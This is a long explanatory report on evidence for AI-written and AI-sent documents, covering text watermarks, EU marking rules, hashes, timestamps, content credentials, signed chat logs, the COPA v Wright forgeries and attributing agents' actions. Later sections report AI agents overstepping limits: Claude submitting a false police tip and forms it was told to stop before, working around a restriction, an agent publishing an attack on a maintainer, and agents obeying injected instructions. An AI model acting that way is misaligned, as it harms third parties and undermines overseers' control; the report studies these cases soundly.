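Whether a watermark can be detected in polished or translated text depends on how many of the words the AI chose. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's choices to detect, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that even proofread text may sometimes trigger the detector. Anthropic also says its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A positive result alone therefore can't show that a student broke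 a rule that allows proofreading but bans AI drafting.

A watermark can also survive a dishonest change, so a positive result is no evidence that the text is unaltered. Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, that a watermark sturdy enough to withstand editing lets someone alter a marked text and attribute the altered version to the provider. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. The warehouse owner's employee changed one digit in the report, and any watermark would have survived almost untouched.

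Tamim and Khan also mention that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit traces of the watermark, so a positive result might point to the wrong company's system.

A watermark can occasionally help date a document. OpenAI announced its text watermark in October 2026. A strong textGrain result on a report dated March 2026 would suggest that someone had generated or reworked the wording months after that date.

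### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output, as far as technically feasible, so that a machine can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that providers need not mark anything generated before 2 August.

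The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must convince the authorities that its own measures are adequate. Signatories must watermark free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The Code exempts shorter texts, including any as short as those in Tamim and Khan's experiment, on the grounds that they are too short to mark with even basic reliability. If the text is in a Word document or a PDF, the provider must normally add signed metadata as well.

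The Code also permits logging, in which a provider stores its system's output word for word and later checks whether a disputed text appears there. An exact match of several hundred words would be much better evidence that the system wrote the text than a statistical pattern. But logging is optional, users must be able to control what the provider keeps and for how long, and the Code does not impose a general duty to keep prompts. A log of output alone would show what the chatbot wrote but not what the user asked for.

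An early draft of the Code would have required publishers to use separate labels for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped that scheme, and Freshfields notes that this version doesn't distinguish between the two for marking purposes. The Act does contain an exception for AI that merely assists, but Puccetti found that the Act didn't define the term. A mark required by European law therefore can't settle whether a student used AI to draft an essay or only to revise it.

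California's AI Transparency Act, which CREATe says takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Its marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text, so they are little help with a disputed essay or report. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in a file's metadata, but generally only encourage watermarks. If someone pastes the words into a new file, that file may have neither kind of label.

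### Which chatbots mark their text

According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code that covers providers by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, is not on the list. A signature is a commitment and doesn't show that a particular product marked a particular text.

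| Provider | Watermark | Text that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Most of its AI-generated text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output from supported Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible EU users; output for business and developer customers who opt in through its API, worldwide |

Information Age describes Google's marking, and *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes OpenAI's. Because OpenAI's marking is for EU users, an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student in Ohio might carry no mark, while a supported Claude model should mark its response to the same request. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which now include many from before August 2026. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer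 has changed certain settings.

### Why a missing mark proves little

A negative result means only that the program didn't find one provider's pattern. The text might come from another company's chatbot, a downloaded model that adds no mark, or a time before marking began. For example, OpenAI hadn't yet announced its watermark in March 2026, so if the engineer used ChatGPT then, a negative result would not be evidence of who wrote the report.

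Editing quickly weakens the evidence, even when the right system marked the text. By OpenAI's figures, an unchanged 200-token passage tests negative 99 per cent of the time if it never carried the mark and 20 per cent of the time if it did, so a negative result is about five times as likely without the mark. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the rates are 99 and 83 per cent, and a negative result is only 1.2 times as likely without the mark. A student can't clear their name with a negative result, and a university shouldn't treat a student's failure to obtain one as suspicious.

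A positive result from the same test is 80 times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text if nobody has changed the passage, and still 17 times as likely after the changes. A positive result is therefore useful evidence of composition, but a panel still has to consider the base rate, as with any other detector.

### Obtaining a test

The people in a dispute may not be able to run the test themselves. Because text watermarks are less reliable than those in images, the Code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, law enforcement, the media, researchers and educational organisations. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups like these and some businesses. OpenAI gives access to researchers first. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant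 limitations".

This caution is reasonable, but it could be unfair in a disciplinary case because the university may qualify for access while the accused student may not. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early text watermark while working at OpenAI. Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective way to check a text.

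The Code requires several things that would help in a dispute. On request, a signatory's detector must provide a digitally signed result with a hash of the tested text, the time of the test and an identifier for the detection tool. Whoever runs the test should download this result, because the provider must delete the submitted text immediately afterwards. When a provider replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks, so a later examiner should be able to repeat the test. The Code also requires providers to measure their detectors' error rates on varied texts, but it sets no maximum false-positive rate.

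By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check a text against more than one company's watermark. They can do this through a common method of access, a shared detection service, a public "signpost" in the text that points to the right detector, or something similar. Checking several companies' marks at once would save time but could produce more false alarms, as running several ordinary detectors can. A university that uses such a service should disclose every result, including the negative ones, and run the same tests on any earlier drafts the student wants checked.

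## Proving the date and that nothing was changed

A watermark would survive the change from four tonnes to five, so it wouldn't expose the edit, and it usually gives little evidence of when someone finished a report. Hashes, digital signatures and trusted timestamps address both problems directly, and they work on any file, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But someone has to apply them before the dispute begins. If nobody did, examiners have to look for signs of a false date in the file and on the computer that held it.

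### Sealing the safety report

Suppose that on 5 March the engineer saves the four-tonne report as a PDF and seals it with signing software, which works in three steps:

1. It computes the file's hash. With SHA-256, a common formula, the result is always 64 characters long, and changing "four" to "five" produces a completely different one. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible hashes, so nobody can realistically make a second file with the same hash.
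2. It combines the hash with the engineer's private key, a secret number, to make a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can make one. A certificate from a company that has checked the engineer's identity links the public key to the engineer's name.
3. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, 09:42 on 5 March, and signs the hash and the time together with its own key.

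Two years later, the engineer and the owner each give their copy of the report to an expert, along with the signature and the timestamp.

| Check | Engineer's four-tonne file | Owner's five-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the hash and test it against the signature | Match | No match |
| Check that the engineer's certificate was valid on 5 March | Valid | Irrelevant, because the signature belongs to another file |
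| Check the authority's signature on the timestamp | Genuine, 09:42 on 5 March | Says nothing about this copy |

The certificate may have expired by then, but the timestamp shows that the engineer signed while it was still valid.

These checks show that someone with the engineer's key signed the four-tonne file by 09:42, and that the five-tonne copy is a different file. They don't show who made the change or how large it was. Saving a PDF again can alter its hash as completely as rewriting it, so the expert still has to compare the two texts. The engineer could also have sent the owner an unsigned five-tonne version, so the email that delivered the report still matters.

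### A latest date, not a date of writing

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not when it was written or who wrote it. The owner alleges that the engineer finished the report only after the platform went into use on 4 March, and a timestamp from 5 March is consistent with both sides' accounts. A timestamp from the evening of 3 March would have refuted the allegation, at least for the version it covered.

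A file can prove its *earliest* possible date only if it contains something that nobody could have had before then. For example, if the report included the code from a timestamp that an authority issued at noon on 3 March, the engineer must have finished that version after that time, because nobody could have predicted the code.

A dishonest engineer could also timestamp a four-tonne version and a five-tonne version on the same morning, then produce whichever one suited the later lawsuit. Both timestamps would be genuine. Sending the hash to the owner at the time would prevent this, because the engineer would then have committed to one version.

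### RFC 3161 and EU qualified timestamps

The usual standard is RFC 3161, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2001. The user's software sends the authority a hash and the name of the formula that produced it, often with a random number to stop anyone passing off an old reply as a new one. The authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the report, which helps if the contents are confidential. The standard forbids the authority to identify the requester in the token, so showing that the engineer asked for it also requires the engineer's own signature.

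Under Article 41 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, a court can't reject a timestamp as evidence merely because it is electronic or isn't "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court must also presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data it covers is intact, so an opponent who disputes either point has to produce evidence against it. To issue a qualified timestamp, an officially approved provider must use a clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time and bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes. Every member state must recognise a qualified timestamp issued in any other.

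The presumption doesn't cover authorship or the truth of the contents. A qualified timestamp on the safety report would not prove that the engineer had inspected the platform. Outside the EU, a party may need an expert to explain the timestamp, although under US rules on self-authenticating electronic records it can sometimes authenticate the file without calling a witness.

### Content credentials

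A content credential is a signed record of how a file was made and edited, attached or linked to that file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A C2PA credential consists of assertions, a claim and a digital signature. Assertions are individual statements, such as a list of editing actions or a hash of the content. The claim refers to a set of these assertions, and the signature protects the claim.

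For the safety report, the chatbot's app could attach a credential recording that AI generated the third version. The word processor could then add a second credential that identifies that version as an "ingredient" and lists the later edits. This history would be useful evidence of how the report was written, but only if both programs supported the standard and the engineer moved the text between them as a file, since pasting the words would probably break the link between the credentials.

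Besides confirming that the signature is valid, an examiner should check whether the list of actions is marked as complete or incomplete, as the standard recommends, and which assertions come from the signer rather than from information the signing program merely gathered. A later program may remove certain assertions, such as a thumbnail image, if it records the removal. It may not remove the list of actions or the hash that ties the credential to the file.

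In a PDF, the credential is a small file embedded in the document. Since 2023 the standard has also covered the formats modern word processors use. The EU's Code normally requires AI providers to add signed metadata to these kinds of documents.

C2PA added support for unstructured plain text in version 2.3, in December 2025. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods in version 2.4 for attaching a credential to text. A web page can carry the credential in its code or link to it, and source code or a structured text file can carry it in a comment or header. Ordinary text has no such place, so the program writes the credential in invisible characters at the end. Each byte becomes one of 256 invisible characters, so a 5,000-byte credential would add 5,000 of them to a report with roughly 7,000 visible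 characters.

Encypher, which sells signing services and helped write the text standard, says the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. That should be true if someone copies the whole text into a program that keeps unusual characters. But anyone who copies only the paragraph on the load limit, retypes the text or photographs it will lose the credential. Even if the characters survive, the credential stops matching as soon as someone edits the text. C2PA also allows a credential to be stored in a separate repository, which helps only if the examiner can match the record to the file. A missing credential is not evidence that a person wrote the text, or that anyone removed a credential on purpose.

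### Who vouches for the signer

C2PA (2025) compares its trust system to the certificates behind secure websites and signed PDFs. An issuer confirms the signer's identity and signs the signer's certificate, and a higher authority may vouch for the issuer. A checker follows this chain until it reaches an authority on an approved list. C2PA keeps one list for authorities that certify signing hardware and software, and another for those that certify timestamping services.

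The signer is therefore likely to be a program or the company that makes it, not the person typing. A valid credential from a word processor could show that the program recorded certain edits, but not that the engineer made them.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that trust depends on the identity of the signer. Checking a credential establishes that its parts are intact and belong to the file, but the standard doesn't cover whether the signer's statements are true. Someone who stole the signing key could produce a valid signature without the owner's approval. And if the engineer signs a report with the wrong date at the top, the signature will preserve that date just as it preserves the load limit.

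### Chat logs that reveal tampering

Likewise, signing an exported chat can't rule out edits made before the export. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the user and the provider sign the record together as the conversation develops. Its system, Verifiable Conversation Transcript, treats each question and its answer as one unit. Each unit's hash covers the question, the answer, some details about the exchange and the previous unit's hash. If anyone later alters the second answer, the second unit's hash will change and no longer match the one stored in the third unit.

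A single chain can't represent a conversation in which the user regenerates a reply or edits an old prompt. VCT starts a new branch at that point and keeps the old one. It then combines the last hash of every branch into a Merkle root, a single hash that stands for a whole set of records. With four branches, the calculation works like this:

- hash the first two branches' hashes together to get A;
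- hash the other two together to get B;
- hash A and B together to get the root.

Changing any branch changes the root. To prove that the third branch belongs to the set, someone needs to reveal only that branch's hash, the fourth branch's hash and A. The checker can compute B from the third and fourth hashes, then compute the root from A and B, without reading the other branches. The saving grows with the size of the set. Proving that one record belongs to a set of a million takes only about 20 additional hashes.

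VCT uses the same method to combine all of a user's conversations into one root for the account, and both the user and the provider sign it. Neither can then rewrite an old conversation without contradicting a root that the other holds. The user's devices also compare signed roots, in case the provider shows them different histories.

When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces the conversation's root with one that marks the deletion and still commits to the earlier state. An examiner could see that a conversation had existed, but couldn't recover its words from a hash. This is a reasonable compromise between privacy and evidence, though a court would have to decide whether the user had a good reason to delete the conversation.

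In the warehouse case, VCT would have recorded the engineer's two rejected versions as separate branches, but it also lets users share selected exchanges with fresh signatures from both sides. Such an extract would prove that nobody had altered those exchanges, though it might leave out the rejected versions. The owner should therefore ask for every branch of the conversation, with proof that they lead to the signed root.

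In a test, the security data added about 190 bytes, or 0.9 per cent, to 21 kilobytes of text. The main cryptographic operations took from less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds in the Python prototype. Storage and processing time are therefore not much of an objection. A harder problem is persuading providers to give up some control over how they store conversations.

### Signing each request and reply

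*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a simpler system for programs that call an AI model through a provider's programming interface (API). With each reply, the provider returns a signed record containing a hash of the request and a hash of the output. If the reply arrives in pieces, each new hash also depends on the previous pieces, so the program can tell if any are missing, altered or out of order.

Software often changes a request on its way to the model, for example by adding instructions. AEX lets the user choose which parts of the request the signature must cover, and trusted intermediaries can sign receipts for the changes they make. Such a system is useful partly because some services only claim to offer a well-known model. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services in 187 research papers, and nearly 46 per cent of the services tested failed a check of the model's identity.

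AEX doesn't prove that the output is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that a particular model produced it. If the provider is dishonest, the signature proves only that the provider signed the record.

| | VCT | AEX |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | The state of a whole account | One request and its output |
| Who signs | The user and the provider | The provider or a trusted intermediary |
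| Best use in a dispute | Showing that nobody rewrote a conversation | Showing which output a program received for a given request |
| Main gap | A shared extract can be selective | A party can produce only the exchanges that help it |

No large provider appears to offer VCT or AEX. When Xing and colleagues presented VCT in June 2026, they wrote that existing platforms had no reliable way to verify what a model had generated, in what context and when. Guan tested AEX with a prototype and a simulated provider. For now, someone with an important chat can export it promptly and timestamp the export, which at least limits how long anyone had to edit it.

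### A false date in court: COPA v Wright

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the English High Court to declare that he was not. Wright relied on drafts, notes, code and accounts that appeared to predate Bitcoin's launch in 2009 or to record his early part in it, so the case depended heavily on whether their dates were genuine.

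The main judgment's section *Developments in the expert evidence* records that the two sides' document experts jointly examined 47 of the documents on which Wright relied. They agreed that 32 had manipulated dates in their metadata or were unreliable for other reasons. The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) set out the evidence document by document and upheld every allegation of forgery.

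| Document | Claimed date | Trace that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, "Project BlackNet" | 3 October 2002 | Metadata showing that someone made the PDF with Word 2013, in February 2014 |
| Computer code | October 2007 | A call to a software library from a 2011 standard |
| Notes on message systems | By 31 October 2007 | A text-editor version from a 2020 Windows update |
| Paper on how Bitcoin transactions spread | 12 December 2008 | A hidden Grammarly timestamp from April 2017 |
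| Essay on economic security | 5–7 November 2008 | A recorded editing time of over 57 days, in a file last saved less than two days after its creation |
| Bitcoin accounts | 2009–2010 | An audit log showing that someone entered them on 6–7 March 2020 |

Most of these traces set an earliest possible date, because nobody could have used the software before it existed. The essay's editing time is a different kind of clue, because it was longer than the whole period between the file's creation and its last save. Leaving a file open can produce a long editing time, but according to the expert evidence, only backdating could produce one longer than that period.

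The most elaborate forgery was a copy of an entire hard drive, which Wright presented as a "time capsule" from 31 October 2007. It started as a genuine copy of a 2007 computer. In September 2023, shortly after COPA's expert had criticised his earlier documents, Wright set a computer's clock back to 2007 and added new files to the copy. The original computer ran Windows XP, but the copy contained a type of log that only later versions of Windows keep, and it recorded edits on 17 September 2023. Windows also labels files with an identifier for the user account. More than 99 per cent of the user files had the identifier from the original computer, but 71 of the files that Wright relied on had a different one.

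COPA's expert also recovered deleted drafts from the same device. In one, someone had changed "the original Bitcoin white paper" to "the proposed timecoin system". In another, a reference to the Data Protection Act 2018 became "data protection law globally". A deleted section of a paper dated September 2007 began "Certainly, here's the LaTeX code for Section 7", which is how ChatGPT might introduce a reply. The version Wright gave to the court omitted this introduction but kept the generated text. Wright said that ChatGPT had copied *his* work. That might have explained a similar style, but it would not explain why the draft contained a chatbot's reply to a request for Section 7.

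Wright then turned to files that contained little metadata. He said he had written the Bitcoin white paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses plain text, and offered files from his account with Overleaf, an online editor. Overleaf had kept its own edit history, which showed that Wright created the main file as a blank document on 19 November 2023 and made at least 211 edits by 1 December. The court watched an animation of those edits. Experts for both sides agreed that the real author had used a different program, OpenOffice.

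One forgery failed a check similar to the hash comparison for the safety report. Someone had edited an early copy of the Bitcoin program to name Wright as its author, but had left in the old checksum, a short code computed from the program's contents, which no longer matched the edited file. Wright accepted that the file was a forgery and blamed an unnamed former employee.

After finding that dates were false, the court still had to decide who had falsified them. Wright blamed hackers, staff and shared computer systems. To plant the files on the hard drive, a hacker would have had to guess which ones Wright would later rely on, and would also have had to leave behind drafts of the forgeries. Wright had control of the documents and had refused to let COPA inspect the devices they came from, and the changes consistently helped his claim. The High Court found "without hesitation" that he was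 responsible. His own experts had often supported COPA's technical findings.

Wright had once said he would prove his claim with a digital signature from a key linked to Bitcoin's earliest records. In 2019 he argued instead that a signature shows only that someone possesses a key, not that they created Bitcoin. That is generally true, but the judge noted that Wright made this argument after failing to provide a proper signature in public. In *COPA v Wright*, an account from COPA's law firm, Wortley (2024) reports that Mr Justice Mellor declared that Wright was not Satoshi as soon as closing arguments ended. The written judgment found forgery "on a grand scale", and the court issued a worldwide injunction restricting further lawsuits.

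Few disputed documents will contain this many traces, and a single odd date can have an innocent cause. Copying a file to a new laptop may give it a new creation date, and a computer's clock may be wrong. If the engineer's PDF appeared to date from April, an examiner should compare it with the email from March before suspecting forgery. The examiner should scrutinise the owner's five-tonne copy just as carefully, starting with the original file on the owner's system.

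## Tying an AI agent's document to the person behind it

The High Court could tie the forgeries to Craig Wright because he controlled the files and the changes helped his claim. That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, which can write and send a document before anyone has read it. The date may be right and the text unaltered, but a model wrote the document, nobody adopted it as their own, and several people may have directed the agent.

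Suppose the engineer's firm runs an agent in its email system. The engineer has told it to sort incoming mail and keep clients happy. An outside contractor configured it and let it send messages without approval. It uses the office manager's account and a model from a large AI company. On 10 March, without being asked, it emails the warehouse owner to offer monthly inspections of the platform at $150 a visit instead of the firm's usual $1,500. The owner accepts the same day.

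The office manager contributed least to the email, although it carries their name. The engineer set the goal, the contractor decided what the agent could do without asking, and the AI company trained the model that generated the text. A stranger may also have influenced the email, because agents sometimes follow instructions hidden in the messages they read. The email's header identifies only the account. To establish what each party contributed, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, its settings and the log of its calls to the model.

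### Attribution in electronic-transactions law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A party may prove this in any manner, including by showing how reliably a security procedure, such as a password, identifies the sender. The drafters' official comment adds that a person's acts include those of their "electronic agent", which the Act defines as a program used to start an action or respond to a record without human review. The comment treats such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

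Section 14 allows two of these programs to make a contract with each other, even if no person knew of the terms. It also allows one of them to make a contract with a person, such as the warehouse owner.

Under these rules the $150 offer is probably the firm's act. The firm had the agent handle its mail and gave it the power to send messages, so it matters little that nobody asked for this one. The firm would have a stronger argument if an intruder had taken over the account, because the offer would then be the intruder's act. The case would be harder if hidden instructions in an incoming email had prompted the offer, since the instructions would have come from a stranger but the firm's own tool would have sent the offer.

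Attribution doesn't make the offer binding. Under section 9, the offer's effect depends on the circumstances and other law, and under section 14, ordinary contract law determines the terms. The firm could therefore argue that the owner knew, or should have known, that a price one-tenth of the usual was a mistake. An invoice showing that the owner paid $1,500 for the March inspection would help the firm more than any record of how the agent works.

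The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addresses this kind of surprise in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. An owner who had already paid the full price would probably lose on that test, while a new customer might win. The firm could also argue that it used the agent to sort mail, not to sell inspections, but the instruction to keep clients happy weakens that argument. The model law applies only where a legislature has enacted it.

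### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An organisation can be liable for a misleading statement even if the statement isn't an offer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website said passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

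Moffatt's only evidence of the chatbot's words was a screenshot, which was enough because the chatbot was on the airline's site and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. An organisation that holds the full log is in a weak position to dispute a customer's screenshot.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It did not hold that companies are automatically liable for what their chatbots say. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

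### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. There was no witness. Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a flaw in a server or worked around a restriction.

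Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the main passages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but had not told it to avoid forms. The ban on giving personal data may be why the tip was anonymous.

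The police system had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the website's tip records. Anthropic's own test logs linked the tip to the company, and the police record confirmed the link.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and reached lower-risk tests like this one last. The evidence had existed since the first night, but nobody had read it. The police told ABC News that Anthropic notified them on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip (*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic says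 it disclosed the tip on 8 October, as soon as the technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Attribution was simple once someone looked, because Anthropic had set the task, configured the test and supplied the model. If another company had run the same test, that company would have had the instructions, and Anthropic might have had only records of the calls to its model.

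The model's purpose is less certain. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. The obvious evidence is the transcript, which belongs to the company whose conduct is in question. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

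### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent accused a volunteer programmer of prejudice, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to the library, and that Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post making the accusation. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

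The GitHub account led to the agent but not to a person. While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a human might have requested the attack or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the attack might have come from the agent's "soul" file, which sets an agent's personality in the OpenClaw software. The operator and the agent can both edit this file, so a copy saved after the attack wouldn't show who had added a hostile line. An investigator would need every dated version, with a record of who made each change.

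Shambaugh hoped that someone would chart the times of day when the account was active. Such a chart might suggest when a person was at the keyboard, but scheduled tasks would obscure the pattern. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's later post on the operator, describes an agent that ran on a schedule with minimal supervision and used models from several providers. With several providers involved, even a cooperative one might hold only part of the log.

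The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment", apologised to Shambaugh, and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. That claim comes from an unnamed person with an obvious interest in distancing himself from the post, but it could be checked against the instructions, the soul file's history and the providers' logs.

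Shambaugh thought it made little difference whether a person had ordered the post, because the agent did not refuse to write it and the harm was the same. A commenter objected that the distinction was very important, because blurring it lets people pass off deliberate bad behaviour as a program's mistake. The commenter has the better argument when a person's responsibility is at issue, because ordering an attack is a different fault from failing to supervise a program.

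In a story about the incident, Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. He asked the publication for a correction, and it withdrew the story and admitted what had happened, but he had nobody to ask about the agent's post.

### What a record of delegation must hold

A record of delegation connects what a person asked for to what the agent did. For the inspection offer, it would need at least these entries:

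| Entry | In the email case | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Sort incoming mail and keep clients happy", from the engineer, with the date | Who set the goal, and whether it covered this email |
| Authority | Permission to send without approval, set by the contractor; no limit on prices | What the agent could do, and who allowed it |
| Account | The office manager's mailbox, with a separate login for the agent | Whether the agent or a person was using the account |
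| Model version | The provider and exact model for each call | Which system chose the words |
| Action | The full email, its recipient and time, and the message that set it off | What the agent sent, and whether a stranger's text influenced it |
| Approval | None | Whether anyone adopted the email |

The instruction and the authority need separate entries because they can conflict. In another of Anthropic's tests, described by Novaknown, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but it submitted several because it expected a further confirmation page. Separate entries would show that Claude's settings allowed it to submit the forms even though its instruction was to stop first.

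An approval entry should record both the click and what the person saw. If the office manager approved 40 emails in ten seconds, the log would be poor evidence that anyone had read the one about inspections. If nobody approved an email, the log should record that explicitly, because an empty field could also mean that the entry was lost.

The firm could alter its own log, so it should timestamp the entries. Signed receipts such as AEX's could also support the record of each request and reply. Someone also has to look at the log. Anthropic might have noticed the Philadelphia tip in July if it had received an alert for every form submitted without approval.

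### Storing each request with the edit it caused

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, September 2026) proposes a way to keep part of this record inside an ordinary writing project. In its system, Reactant, an author types a short instruction, such as "shorten", beside a passage, and an agent carries it out. Reactant handles instructions one at a time and stores the exact request for each, along with its place in the document, the type of task, the model's name if available, and the text before and after.

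The agent must also submit a list of its edits, linking each changed word to the one it replaced. These links can't be established by comparing two snapshots. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word, or deleted it and independently written a new one. Reactant checks that the listed edits turn the old text into the new. Xiao calls the result "verified", but this means only that the list is consistent with the snapshots, not that the agent described its edits truthfully or that the new text is correct.

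Xiao tested Reactant on the paper's own introduction. The history contained 38 completed requests, 20 carried out by OpenAI's Codex and 18 by Anthropic's Claude Code. Clicking the word "faster" in one sentence brought up the instruction that had introduced it, which was to leave out a cited paper's name and explain how the point agreed with earlier findings. The history also included 23 states reflecting changes made outside Reactant, which can't distinguish changes a person typed from those pasted from another chatbot.

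Three colleagues used the system for more than four months, each for at least 100 requests. One traced a puzzling passage in a student's paper to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change a second file. A dispute over how a person directed an agent would also raise the question of which instruction led to a passage. But the users were experienced academics who agreed to share their experiences, and Xiao ran no formal comparison with other tools.

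The records have gaps as evidence against an opponent. Xiao's list of their contents doesn't include who typed the request or whether anyone approved the result. The records are stored in the author's own project folder, so a dishonest author could rebuild the history unless someone else held a dated hash of it. Reactant records edits to files, so an agent that sends email would need a separate log of what it sent.

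### Who should answer for what the agent sends

One argument for holding the deployer responsible for everything an agent sends is that the recipient can't see the agent's instructions or settings, while the deployer chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can restrict it. This rule also avoids rewarding neglect. If failing to read an agent's posts were a complete defence, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have been safest never reading them.

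Others would base liability on control or foreseeability. The engineer's firm can't inspect how the AI company trained its model, and the contractor may have let the agent send documents without approval and without telling the engineer. If the firm always pays, the AI company and the contractor have less reason to be careful. Failures also become easier to foresee as companies publish them. Since Anthropic's October disclosure, a business that lets an agent use web forms unsupervised would struggle to argue that a wrongly submitted form was unforeseeable.

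A control test is hard to use because the injured party usually has to prove control from other people's logs. For contracts and statements to customers, it therefore makes sense to hold the deployer responsible first, since the deployer can produce the record of delegation and seek a contribution from the contractor or the AI company. The deployer should still have a defence when the recipient must have noticed the mistake, as the UNCITRAL model law provides. Neither approach helps a victim who can't identify the deployer.

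To convict someone of making a false police report, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the person knew it was false. Anthropic says nobody at the company knew of the Philadelphia tip until September, so a prosecutor would need an instruction or approval showing that someone did.

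## Getting the evidence admitted

An agent's log containing the missing instruction or approval helps a prosecutor only if the court admits it, and the same is true of records in a civil suit. Suppose the warehouse owner sues in a US federal court, and the chatbot's maker was already watermarking its text when the engineer wrote the safety report. The parties have four exhibits: an export of the engineer's chat, the report's version history, a detector score of 98 per cent and a positive watermark result. All four must be relevant and not privileged. The judge must then consider whether each is genuine, whether it contains hearsay and whether it amounts to expert opinion.

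Federal courts are used to records of past events, such as the chat and the version history. The rules of evidence fit the score and the watermark result less well because those are a program's conclusions.

### Authentication

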